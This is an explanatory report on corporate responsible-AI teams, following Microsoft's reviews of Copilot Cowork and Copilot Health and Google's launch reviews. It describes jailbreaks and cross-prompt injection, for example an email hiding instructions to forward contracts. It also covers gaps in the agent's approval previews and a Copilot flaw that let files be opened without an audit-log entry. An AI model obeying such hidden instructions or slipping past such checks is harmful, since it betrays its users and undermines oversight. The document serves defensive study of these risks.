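# Corporate responsible-AI teams: what they do, how they assess harms before release, and whether they work

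## What responsible-AI teams are and how they arose

A responsible-AI team is a group inside a company that finds and reduces the harms its AI products may cause to users or others. Such a team examines products like Copilot Health, a chatbot that answers questions about users' health and can draw on the medical records and wearable-device data they share. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of adults in the United States in May 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two risks that staff identified before release. One was that the chatbot might answer without knowing an important fact, as when a user asks about a sore calf but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot, so an answer about muscle strain could keep this user from seeing a doctor, even if it would be right for most people with sore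 calves. The other risk was that the chatbot might base its advice on poor sources, such as an unknown person's blog.

An ordinary software test would pass the answer about muscle strain, because the program ran and printed nothing false. Responsible-AI teams look for such failures, and for products that treat some groups of people worse than others, produce abusive or dangerous material, or are easy to misuse. Much of the work leads up to a pre-release review, which a product must pass before launch and which can end in approval, conditions, delay or refusal.

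### How companies organise the work

Large companies tend to divide responsible-AI work among several bodies, and as of 2026 Microsoft has most of the usual ones. Its central policy office, the Office of Responsible AI, runs the sensitive-use review, which is an extra check on uses that could affect life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Since 2025 the office has also given early guidance on capabilities that no formal policy yet covers. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest rewrite of the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard.

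A central office cannot attend every product meeting. Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases for review in the year to June 2026, around ten every working day. The company therefore relies on champions, employees in the product groups who help their colleagues apply the rules. Champions know the product and its deadlines far better than a policy office could, but they may have to slow down a launch that the people they work with are preparing.

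Specialists do the more technical work. Microsoft's AI Red Team does red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully so that engineers can fix the faults. A research group, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, studies whether the company's tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

The Responsible AI Council sits above all of these, led jointly by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. Under them, division-level leaders put policy changes into practice and work with the champions. The heads of the programme also report on progress to the board's environmental, social and public policy committee. The Council holds its oversight meetings quarterly, so it can hardly be deciding thousands of individual launches. More likely,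 it settles policy and hears disputes that the programme brings to it.

Google reviews models and applications separately, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). At Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, a review board called the Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central expert reviews and more specialised forums. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council makes recommendations about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work).

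Experts disagree somewhat about how far to centralise responsible AI. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, the journal and the consultancy BCG asked twelve experts whether one function should manage it. Half agreed, but eleven of the twelve described a mixture in which a central team sets standards and business units carry them out. Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI at the clothing retailer H&M, wanted a central team for strategy and champions to spread the responsibility. Paula Goldman of Salesforce pointed out that engineering, security, legal and product staff each handle part of the problem, which is harmful unless somebody can see the whole. The dissenter, Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, argued that a single system of control becomes a handicap once a project is complex.

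This is the opinion of a dozen people, several of whom hold the posts being discussed, and nobody measured whether mixed structures catch more harms. The article's most useful point is its warning that a central team will have responsibility without authority unless the company spells out what the team may decide. An organisation chart cannot establish that authority, which reorganisations and dismissals have tested at several companies.

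### Where the job borders on others

Content moderation is the enforcement of rules about what people may post or create on a service. A moderator typically judges one item or account, while a responsible-AI team tries to work out what a product will tend to do and then changes the product. Generative AI has made this distinction less clear because the company's own system now produces the text and images. Google's rules on child safety, sexual content and medical information, for example, apply to what its models produce. An executive from each field signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026): Laurie Richardson from Trust & Safety, the industry's usual name for moderation and anti-abuse work, and Helen King from the responsibility group at Google DeepMind.

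Privacy compliance is older and rests more directly on law. Its specialists determine whether the company may collect a piece of personal data, how long it may keep it and who may see it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible-AI work. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, developers often saw no connection between their own jobs and fairness or explainability, but they did worry about privacy because of European and Californian data law.

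The two jobs overlap when an assistant remembers its users. A privacy lawyer would check whether users consented and how their data is stored. A responsible-AI reviewer would also ask whether a lonely user might come to depend on an assistant that remembers so much. Microsoft now has a policy for such cases that covers memory and open-ended conversation and sets stricter safeguards for young people.

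Frontier-safety work deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over the system. It focuses on what a model could do in the hands of the most dangerous users, whatever product it ends up in. Google has a separate Frontier Safety Framework for this work, based on capability thresholds beyond which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025.

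The separation is only partial. Microsoft wrote its 2026 Standard so that teams building frontier models would reach the same requirements through it as through the frontier framework. Google has added harmful manipulation of users to its list of severe risks, and a team reviewing an ordinary consumer chatbot would worry about milder forms of it.

### The NIST framework

Microsoft organises its programme around the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards body. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. As Microsoft summarises them, governing means defining policies and driving their implementation, and mapping means identifying the risks that apply to a technology. Measuring means assessing those risks and the effect of mitigations, which are changes meant to make a harm rarer or less severe.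 Managing means putting mitigations in place until the risk is acceptable.

Copilot Health went through all four:

- **Govern:** Microsoft's rules sent the product to a sensitive-use review because of the nature of health information.
- **Map:** The product team and the Office of Responsible AI listed the likely harms, among them the answer given without enough context.
- **Measure:** The team ran automated tests, and more than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, judged the product.
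- **Manage:** The designers had the chatbot ask follow-up questions, so that the flight has a chance of coming up.

Teams don't always follow the listed order. If testing turns up a fault, a team may have to go back to mapping risks. Microsoft also adds two stages, one for the release decision and one for what happens afterwards. The framework organizes work more than it sets a standard of safety. Microsoft describes the last function in terms of an "acceptable level" of risk, but someone still has to decide what that level is for a chatbot that gives advice about chest pain.

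The same four words have served elsewhere. Google (2025) used them as the headings for its annual responsibility report.

### From principles to routine

According to Deng and colleagues, most technology companies started active work on responsible AI in 2018. That year, Google adopted its AI Principles and Microsoft commissioned a human-rights assessment of AI. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Standard in 2019. Model cards, which are short documents that describe a model for the people who will use it, also date from 2019. Google compares them to nutrition labels.

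Daily practice lagged well behind the principles. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues collected, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had often did so because one employee cared about it or an outsider had already complained. Some developers found a bias by chance, and others began checking after a casual conversation at work. In one study, staff were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", which is not the same as looking for harmful bias. Researchers often had to bring fairness tools themselves and ask participants to try them.

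Microsoft revised its Standard in 2022, based on its experience of running the programme. From about 2023 the studies describe more regular practices, with in-house procedures for fairness testing and dedicated posts for engineers, user researchers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. In some companies the quality of a person's documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

This trend is probably real, but its size is hard to judge. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft. Most of the comparison over time is also between different groups of interviewees, so some of the change could come from whom the researchers chose to interview. Vaast avoided that problem by speaking to the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they did perceive a broad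 shift towards treating AI ethics as important. They reported a change in attitudes, though, which is easier to bring about than a change in products.

Generative AI then changed the teams' work. An older machine-learning system usually had one defined use, such as scoring loan applications, and a reviewer could examine the model, its training data and that use, but a chatbot has no single defined use. In 2023, Microsoft wrote requirements for generative AI, and researchers published a taxonomy of harms that Google has since drawn on in its pre-launch risk assessments.

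Microsoft added more rules in response to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending email or operating a web browser. It issued guidance on them in 2024 and 2025 and rebuilt the whole Standard over the following year. The new version has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and separate requirements for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversation. This lets the company change one part without revising the rest. For the first time, the Standard also has a chapter on how Microsoft itself uses AI, including systems it gets from other companies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a post that accompanied the transparency report, describes the whole programme as nearly a decade old.

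### How common the function is

According to the summary of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the number of AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025. The share of surveyed businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% over the same year.

The first figure comes from a chart in which the share of respondents who said an AI-specific role had the main responsibility for AI governance in their company rose from 14% to 17%. This increase of three percentage points reflects who is in charge of AI governance, not the number of jobs.

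Both figures come from a survey that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest round covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The previous round, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries. McKinsey labels the two rounds 2025 and 2026, while Stanford labels them 2024 and 2025. The survey excludes China, and the methods appendix of the Stanford HAI report does not explain how McKinsey chose the participants.

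Even if both rounds had been random samples, a shift from 14% to 17% between groups of that size could easily be chance. The fall from 24% to 11% is much too large for that, but the true share of companies without a policy is probably above 11%. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, and a company that has never thought about the subject is less likely to employ such a person. The 11% figure also comes from a question about what effect such policies had had, in which "have not implemented" was one possible answer.

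A company can also have an AI policy without a dedicated team. In the latest survey round, 21% of respondents named information security as the main owner of AI governance and 19% named risk and compliance, both ahead of the AI-specific roles. The share naming risk and compliance had risen six points in a year, twice the gain of the dedicated roles. Another 5% had no owner, down from 9%. So in most of these companies an older department handles AI governance, often alongside other work.

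McKinsey found that companies with a clear owner for responsible AI scored higher on its four-level scale of responsible-AI maturity. Those where the owner was a dedicated role or an audit and ethics team averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 where no function was accountable. The scale rates the practices a company has in place, and a well-organised programme would include putting someone in charge, so one would expect about this gap even if the owners had prevented no harm.

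## How a product is reviewed before release

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that Microsoft sells as part of its office software, Microsoft 365. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork breaks it into steps and carries them out. It can send emails, schedule meetings, post in a team's chat and edit files. An agent can send a bad email before the user has a chance to delete it, whereas a chatbot only drafts it. Microsoft opened Cowork to early-access customers in late March 2026 and to business customers generally in June. Before that, Cowork went through one of the company's more demanding reviews.

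### Intake and risk level

A review begins with a form. An employee answers a few factual questions about the planned product or feature, and software directs the team to the requirements that apply. A hypothetical question is whether the product will send messages without a person's approval. An employee with no training in AI risk could probably answer that, but might struggle to judge whether the product is high-risk. Employees with a launch deadline also have a reason to say that it isn't high-risk.

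Sorting is the only automatic step. Experts from the governance teams and the wider responsible-AI community then advise on the case. A form can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, and a wrong answer can lead to a risky product getting a lighter review. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes. With nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases a year, an error rate of 1% would give about 25 products the wrong requirements.

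The paperwork goes through an internal workflow tool, which, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, also gathers the company's responsible-AI requirements in one place.

### The impact assessment

The central document is the impact assessment, a written account of a system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned remedies. The second version of the Standard (Microsoft, 2022) sets out how a team prepares one. The product team fills in a template while it is still deciding what the product is for, and reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team's own division chooses the reviewers through its compliance process, so they may not come from the central office.

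For each intended use, the team explains how the system would solve the problem. It names the people who will operate and oversee the system, and the groups who might get worse service from it. It also lists unsupported uses, which are foreseeable uses that the team has not designed or tested the system for.

In separate documentation, the team sets release criteria, the levels of performance that the product should reach before launch. A fairness criterion, for instance, sets a minimum level of performance for every group and a maximum gap between groups. The team therefore chooses many of the standards by which its own product is judged, but setting them before the tests at least makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

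An assessment at this stage consists mostly of predictions, because nobody has used the product yet. The 2022 rules require the team to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever the team adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Under those rules, Cowork's move from early access to general release would have required an update.

### The Standard after the 2026 rewrite

Microsoft was rewriting the Standard in the year it launched Cowork. The new version has two chapters, and which one applies depends on Microsoft's role. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds: models, platform services on which customers build their own systems, finished applications, and custom systems for a single customer. The Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public through its websites and products.

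Cowork runs on Claude models from Anthropic, another AI company, but Microsoft built the application around them. It therefore falls on the developer side.

The first core requirement in the Developer Chapter is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra work. If so, the team also has to meet what Microsoft calls scenario requirements. An agent like Cowork would have to meet the requirements for agents. A chatbot that remembers its users would instead fall under the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires both techniques to stop the system from acting like a person and limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement.

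A deployer knows less about a product than its developer does, so under Microsoft's Deployer Chapter, staff start with the supplier's documentation. They check whether the application falls into a sensitive or restricted category, assess the risks of the specific use, and add safeguards. They then record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. The application also gets an entry in an internal registry. If something goes wrong later, investigators can see who accepted which risk and why.

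### The sensitive-use review

Some products need more than the standard route. A team must report its product to the Office of Responsible AI if a foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- **Affect a person's legal status or life opportunities.** Microsoft's example is a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare.
- **Cause significant physical or psychological injury.** A workplace safety alarm in a factory would qualify, since workers could get hurt if it failed.
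- **Restrict human rights.** Cameras with computer vision in public spaces could discourage people from assembling.

The test includes misuse, so a team can't avoid the review just by describing a harmless purpose. The office's Sensitive Uses team works with the engineers and can add requirements. The review can cover a single feature as well as a whole product. For example, Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists the memory function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, among the reviewed cases.

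Cowork qualified because it is agentic, meaning it can take actions. That reason doesn't fit neatly under any one of the three criteria. Sending emails and moving files is ordinary office work, but a general-purpose agent could also sort job applications, which would affect life opportunities. Microsoft seems to treat an agent's breadth of abilities as a risk in itself.

Reviewers now spend a good part of their time on agents. Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents, systems that operate a computer, or other autonomy in office work. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, about a fifth of them in healthcare and life sciences and a tenth in financial services.

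The 450 sensitive-use cases and the 2,500 generative-AI cases may overlap, so they can't be added or used to calculate what share of products is sensitive. Both figures count work done and don't measure how many products changed as a result.

### Testing Cowork

At Microsoft, who tests a product depends on how risky it is, according to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a voluntary international questionnaire. Developers generally red-team their own product manually if it is not high-risk, and the company checks their work in a launch readiness assessment. High-risk products go to the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups.

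Most products never reach that team. It carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and more than 100 in 2025. The count of 2,500 generative-AI cases doesn't cover exactly the same period, but the difference in dates can't explain such a large gap. For the great majority of launches, the people who built the product or their close colleagues look for its faults.

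Cowork did receive a specialist review. The Sensitive Uses team worked with the AI Red Team and identified three main areas of risk. One was attack, either by a user or through material the agent reads. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. In a cross-prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. For example, a supplier's message might contain hidden instructions to forward the latest contracts to an outside address.

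The reviewers also worried about harmful content and about plain unreliability. An agent can email the wrong Maria without any attacker's help.

Cowork's developers then built tests for these risks. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, a public document for customers, describes attempts to trick the agent into emailing unintended recipients, acting without approval or exceeding its permissions. Other tests checked whether the agent finished tasks and used the right recipients, dates and file names. AI models known as automated judges did much of the scoring.

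Microsoft reports that the results "showed a higher degree of resistance" to these risks without a loss of performance. It doesn't give a baseline for that comparison, and its case study includes no rates, so readers can't tell whether one hidden instruction in a hundred gets through or one in a hundred thousand. The tests ran with the safeguards switched on, so they measured the protected product rather than the underlying model. That is more useful for a launch decision, as long as the safeguards stay in place.

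### Approval before action

Cowork's main safeguard is to stop before a sensitive action and show the user a preview. The user can then approve the email, meeting or post, or cancel it. Cowork can only reach data its user can already open, and it cannot delete files in the company's cloud storage. It also will not rate individual employees or profile people by protected characteristics. When it detects a possible hidden instruction, it alerts the user.

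Approval is a sensible remedy for both injected instructions and honest mistakes, because a person who reads the preview can catch either. But it has gaps, because Cowork doesn't ask again if the user's first instructions already gave permission, and a user can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action for the rest of the conversation.

According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, the system may ask for approvals when the user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can later run unattended. A user who approves a weekly status email in June therefore does so without seeing what the agent will read in August.

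People may also approve things without reading them. This is a form of automation bias, the 2022 Standard's term for relying too much on a system's output. The Standard requires teams to evaluate whether people can carry out their oversight in realistic conditions, using a near-final version of the product. Microsoft doesn't report such a test in its case study of Cowork, though much of the product's safety depends on how carefully busy employees read each preview, even after seeing many that day.

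### The decision and the phased release

Before launch, assessment teams look at the test results and the safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, had these teams review the evidence for its own image models at every release checkpoint. Each corporate vice president on the Responsible AI Council is accountable for how well their own group follows the rules, and may therefore have to delay that group's products.

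A failed test does not always stop a launch. Under the 2022 Standard, a team whose product misses certain release criteria, such as those for human oversight, must consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment. For a sensitive use, it must also consult the Office of Responsible AI. Together they write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. For fairness, the team must try to reduce differences between groups, document the reasons for any that remain, and tell customers about them.

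The practical case for this flexibility is that generative systems always fail some of the time, so requiring perfect results on every test would block every launch. But flexibility also makes the criteria a starting point for negotiation, and the outcome depends on how hard the reviewers are willing to push.

Cowork went first to customers in Microsoft's Frontier programme, which the company's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* describes as an early-access channel for features still in development. A limited release exposes fewer people to mistakes and gives the team evidence from real offices, where users phrase requests in unexpected ways and inboxes are disorganised. When business customers got general access in June, Microsoft kept the version for personal accounts in preview.

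Copilot Cowork changed somewhat between its preview and its general release. Petri's *Microsoft Releases Copilot Cowork to Automate Enterprise Workflows Across Microsoft 365* reports that the general release added third-party plugins and web browsing. Both let in text from outside the customer's company, which is where hidden instructions tend to come from. The underlying model can also change. The application card names Claude Opus 4.7, while Petri reported Opus 4.8 at launch. The three-month preview therefore gives good evidence about the features it included, but weaker evidence about web browsing or a new model.

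The application card is the main public record of this review. It describes what Cowork is for, how Microsoft tested it and where it falls short. Microsoft also uses the card to tell customers to avoid uses that could cause serious injury or affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, which are two of the three sensitive-use criteria.

Microsoft leaves part of the review to its customers, which may have no responsible-AI team. Under what it calls shared responsibility, they must set their own usage policies and review processes, whichever product they buy. For example, a small recruitment agency that buys Cowork benefits from Microsoft's tests for hidden instructions, but if its staff start using the agent to rank candidates, the agency has to recognise the risk itself.

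### Monitoring and incidents

After launch, product teams collect feedback from users and check logs for signs of trouble. Reports of security and safety problems go to the Microsoft Security Response Center, whose experts decide which ones need a response. Specialists then coordinate the investigation, the repair and communication with those affected. Microsoft usually follows an incident with a postmortem, a written analysis of what went wrong, meant to inform later products. In 2025 the company also wrote standard playbooks for 13 kinds of AI incident, so that security, product and legal staff don't have to improvise.

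The centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of cases as not a vulnerability, 21% as disclosure of information and 13% as harm derived from AI. The centre grew out of computer security, and most of its categories still come from that field. Someone who gets subtly bad advice from a chatbot may never realise that there is anything to report, unlike an outside researcher who finds a way to steal files and knows where to report it.

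Companies keep looking for problems after the review because it can miss some. In one case from this period, external researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's central audit log, a flaw the pre-release checks had missed. Microsoft had a second set of records, without which it would have had much less evidence to examine. It searched more than 90 million security logs for signs of abuse, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed a customer, and repaired the audit log.

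### What Copilot Health added

Copilot Health went through the same kind of sensitive-use review, but judging its answers about symptoms such as calf pain took medical training, which testers didn't need to check whether Cowork had emailed the right person. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated the product for Microsoft, judging its clarity, tone, helpfulness and overall safety. Clinical and safety experts also helped design automated tests that could cover far more conversations than the clinicians could read, and testers looked for unusual cases in which the chatbot might fail.

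To deal with unreliable sources, the team adopted a framework from the National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, for judging the credibility of health information. The chatbot also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

Microsoft studied what users from different socio-economic backgrounds expected of the product, then released it first to users whose demographics matched those of the people it had studied. This phased release was more careful than simply starting small, because the early evidence applied to the people who got the product.

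The scale of demand explains some of the caution. People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products. If Copilot Health answered just 1% of them, one dangerous answer in 100,000 would still mean five a day. A panel of 250 clinicians is large for a product test but would be unlikely to find an error that rare by reading sample answers. Clinicians also cannot tell from an answer what a worried user will do after reading it.

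### Google's launch reviews

Google's process has similar stages. Its staff research the risks, write policies, test products against them, add safeguards, review the launch and monitor what happens afterward. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* groups this work into a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle".

The main structural difference is that Google separates model launches, which go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, from launches of applications built on those models. Microsoft also has separate requirements for models and applications, but its account of reviews emphasizes how people will use the product.

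Google's review of Gemini 3, which the company describes as its most thoroughly evaluated model up to that point, shows what a model review involves. Internal teams red-teamed the model, reviewed its safety, and checked it against the capability thresholds in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, also assessed it, and Google gave early access to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google then published a report explaining how it had tested the model against the thresholds and why it considered the release safe, so outsiders can examine its reasoning as well as see which tests it completed.

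Google also has a specialist group for unstructured attacks, the Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. A Google "exercise" and a Microsoft "operation" could be very different amounts of work, so the counts don't show that Google's team put in three times the effort of Microsoft's red team. A newer group, the Novel AI Testing team, handles advanced agents and assistants that draw on a user's personal data.

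The two companies adopted much the same safeguard for agents. When Gemini acts inside Google's Chrome browser, it must get a person's confirmation before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses login details. Google also added a second AI model that checks each proposed action and can block it if it doesn't fit what the user wanted. That model doesn't get tired after many checks, as an employee might, but it can still make mistakes.

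Microsoft first released Cowork and Copilot Health to selected groups of users, while Google says it expands releases gradually by language and region so that it has time to consider safety in each.

### Who can refuse a launch

Microsoft's clearest refusals come from rules set before anyone proposes a product. The Office of Responsible AI defines a list of restricted uses, and the Deployer Chapter prohibits deployments in those categories. Microsoft has also committed to pausing development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a severe risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The 2022 Standard lets reviewers withhold approval of an impact assessment before development starts, when stopping wastes the least work.

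Some product teams set their own rules for stopping a release. The team that runs Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, halts a deployment if the agent scores below a set standard on automated tests of accuracy and safety.

Cowork is one of the harder cases, products that the rules allow but that carry real risk and will never test perfectly. The Office of Responsible AI can impose requirements on these products, and it helps write the plan when one misses its criteria. The 2022 clauses on missed criteria don't give the office or anyone else a veto. A serious disagreement would presumably go to the vice president in charge and then to the Responsible AI Council. Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

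Google is more explicit about models than about applications. A forum approves model releases and can also withhold approval, so a team with a doubtful model knows whom it has to convince. For applications, Google mentions expert reviews and several forums but doesn't say whether any of them can hold back a product that its managers want to release.

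## How possible harms are identified and measured

Before reviewers can approve a product or hold it back, they need to know what could go wrong with it and how often. This work starts with the impact assessment, where the product team lists the people the system could affect. Users are easy to identify, but a system can also affect people who don't use it. An agent that sends emails also affects the recipients, and a tool that ranks job applications mostly affects the applicants, who may never learn that the employer used AI.

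### Drawing up the list of harms

A team can check its ideas about possible harms against a harm taxonomy, an organised list of the ways AI systems can hurt people. Microsoft's central taxonomy covers dozens of risks in categories such as security, privacy and psychosocial harm, which includes damage to mental health. The company has aligned it with the severity scale its security staff use for reported faults, so a harm identified before launch should have the same name if a customer reports it afterwards.

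Red teams also use taxonomies to organise their work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes their main goal as coverage, meaning a view of all the harms a system could cause.

A taxonomy contains only harms that somebody has already noticed. To find others, Microsoft draws on past incidents, customer feedback and outside research. For agents, it also uses threat modelling, in which engineers examine how each of an agent's tools, permissions and stored memories could fail or help an attacker.

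Research on users helps a team decide which harms deserve the most attention. Microsoft analysed how people use Copilot and found that nearly one in five conversations about health involved users assessing their own symptoms. The Copilot Health team therefore has good reason to worry more about a missing fact, such as a recent long flight when a user reports a sore calf, than about an out-of-date address for a clinic.

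### What red teaming can show

Some harms are found only when people try the product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers on Microsoft's AI Red Team start with the harm a system could do where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways it could happen. The setting matters because the same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, where a mistake can do far more damage.

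Besides playing attackers, the testers in some operations posed as chatbot users in distress, such as one who had lost a loved one or one who spoke of self-harm. Most safety research assumes an attacker, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when someone has worked to get it.

A red team can change its approach in response to what it sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a key advantage over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A team can also bring in subject experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated judges worked well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the red team turned to specialists.

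A single bad answer shows that a product can fail in a given way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". A single bad answer doesn't show how often the product fails. If testers get dangerous advice about calf pain on their fortieth try, that doesn't mean the failure rate is one in forty, because the testers based each try on the earlier ones, and ordinary users won't ask in the same way. The testers may also not know why the product gave that answer or which other questions would produce it.

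A search that finds no faults is harder to interpret, because another team might have found some. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results can depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of testing they do.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how a company could calculate how much evidence of safety a red-team campaign provides when it finds nothing. The company would need to know how often the same campaign succeeds against a system known to be unsafe, and how often against an acceptable one. If those rates were 90% and 10%, a campaign that found nothing would cut the odds that the system is unsafe to one-ninth of their previous value. If the rates were 90% and 85%, it would cut the odds by only a third. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sent a hundred messages, because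 each message built on the last.

Kaur chose these figures to illustrate the logic, and real figures are scarce. AI labs routinely build models they know have a dangerous ability, but almost none report how often their testers manage to bring it out.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection. This criticism is weaker when a company explains what its testers tried and uses another method to estimate how often failures occur.

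### From a worry to a defect rate

That other method is systematic measurement, which means running a fixed set of test inputs and scoring the outputs. As a hypothetical example, a team worried that Copilot Health answers without enough context could proceed like this:

1. Define the harm. "Unsafe advice" is too vague to score, so the team settles on "reassures the user without asking for a fact that could change the advice".
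2. Write scoring rules. An answer about calf pain fails if it suggests a minor cause and doesn't ask about recent travel, surgery or swelling.
3. Generate test inputs. The team writes 600 messages from imaginary users who leave out something important, and varies their ages, symptoms and writing styles.
4. Collect the outputs, with the product's safeguards switched on.
5. Score them. Clinicians or an automated judge apply the rules to each answer.
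6. Divide the failures by the number of answers. If 18 of the 600 fail, the defect rate is 3%.

A failure rate also depends on whether it is calculated per prompt or per answer. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts, and for four of the prompts the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The model therefore failed on 1.2% of prompts, but readers can't tell from this what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which would better reflect what users receive.

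The definition of a harm and the rules for scoring it determine what the resulting number means. Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center has developed a framework for getting both right. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it from the social sciences. Social scientists have spent decades measuring things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Bias and deception in AI systems are hard to measure for much the same reasons.

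The framework has four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term. The team narrows this into a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. It then builds measurement instruments, such as instructions for human raters or an automated judge, and uses them to produce the measurements.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It could use research in linguistics and psychology to list patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and then count how often each appears in the system's output. It also has to choose the raters. Sociolinguists are good at recognising patterns, but members of the groups have experience that the linguists may lack. Crowdworkers cost less but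 may need more training.

Finally, the team questions the result. In this example, a colleague might point out that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, which would make the count too low however carefully the raters worked. The team can also check whether the test covers the whole concept, agrees with other measures of the same thing and predicts later events. For a health chatbot, they could check its predictions by comparing test scores with complaints after launch.

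Defining a harm separately from the tools that measure it lets more people take part. A disabled person with no technical training can object to a definition of demeaning text, but would struggle to find the same fault in the code of an automated judge.

Definitions of harm matter most in borderline cases. When Microsoft staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures from the image model MAI-Image-2, the few they marked as potentially harmful were ambiguous. Some showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. A different rule for such pictures would change the defect rate even if the model stayed the same.

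### When the test changes the answer

Researchers from the Center and their colleagues have found serious faults in published red-teaming results. Many studies compare the safety of systems by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers got a system to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Some were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, complying with only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A system that answered all ten would look dangerous even though it might just be helpful.

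Another fault is giving one method more tries than another. In one study, researchers collected 392 answers to each request when they tested their own method, and in effect counted a success if any answer was harmful. They scored a rival method on a single answer. Their method's success rate was 89% and the rival's was 31%, but much of that gap could come from the extra tries. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

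Judges can also make different mistakes with different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two systems both misbehave half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It raises more false alarms with one system, giving a measured rate of 60%, and misses more harm with the other, giving 46%, though neither system is safer.

These are mostly academic studies of AI models, and company teams may be more or less careful. Microsoft does accept that common red-teaming metrics and automated judges can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. In 2026 it released ASSERT, an open-source tool based on the Center's framework. A team describes a behaviour and a setting in plain language, and AI models draft the definition, the scoring rules and the test cases. People are supposed to check and edit the drafts. The tool then runs the tests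 and records the choices behind the result.

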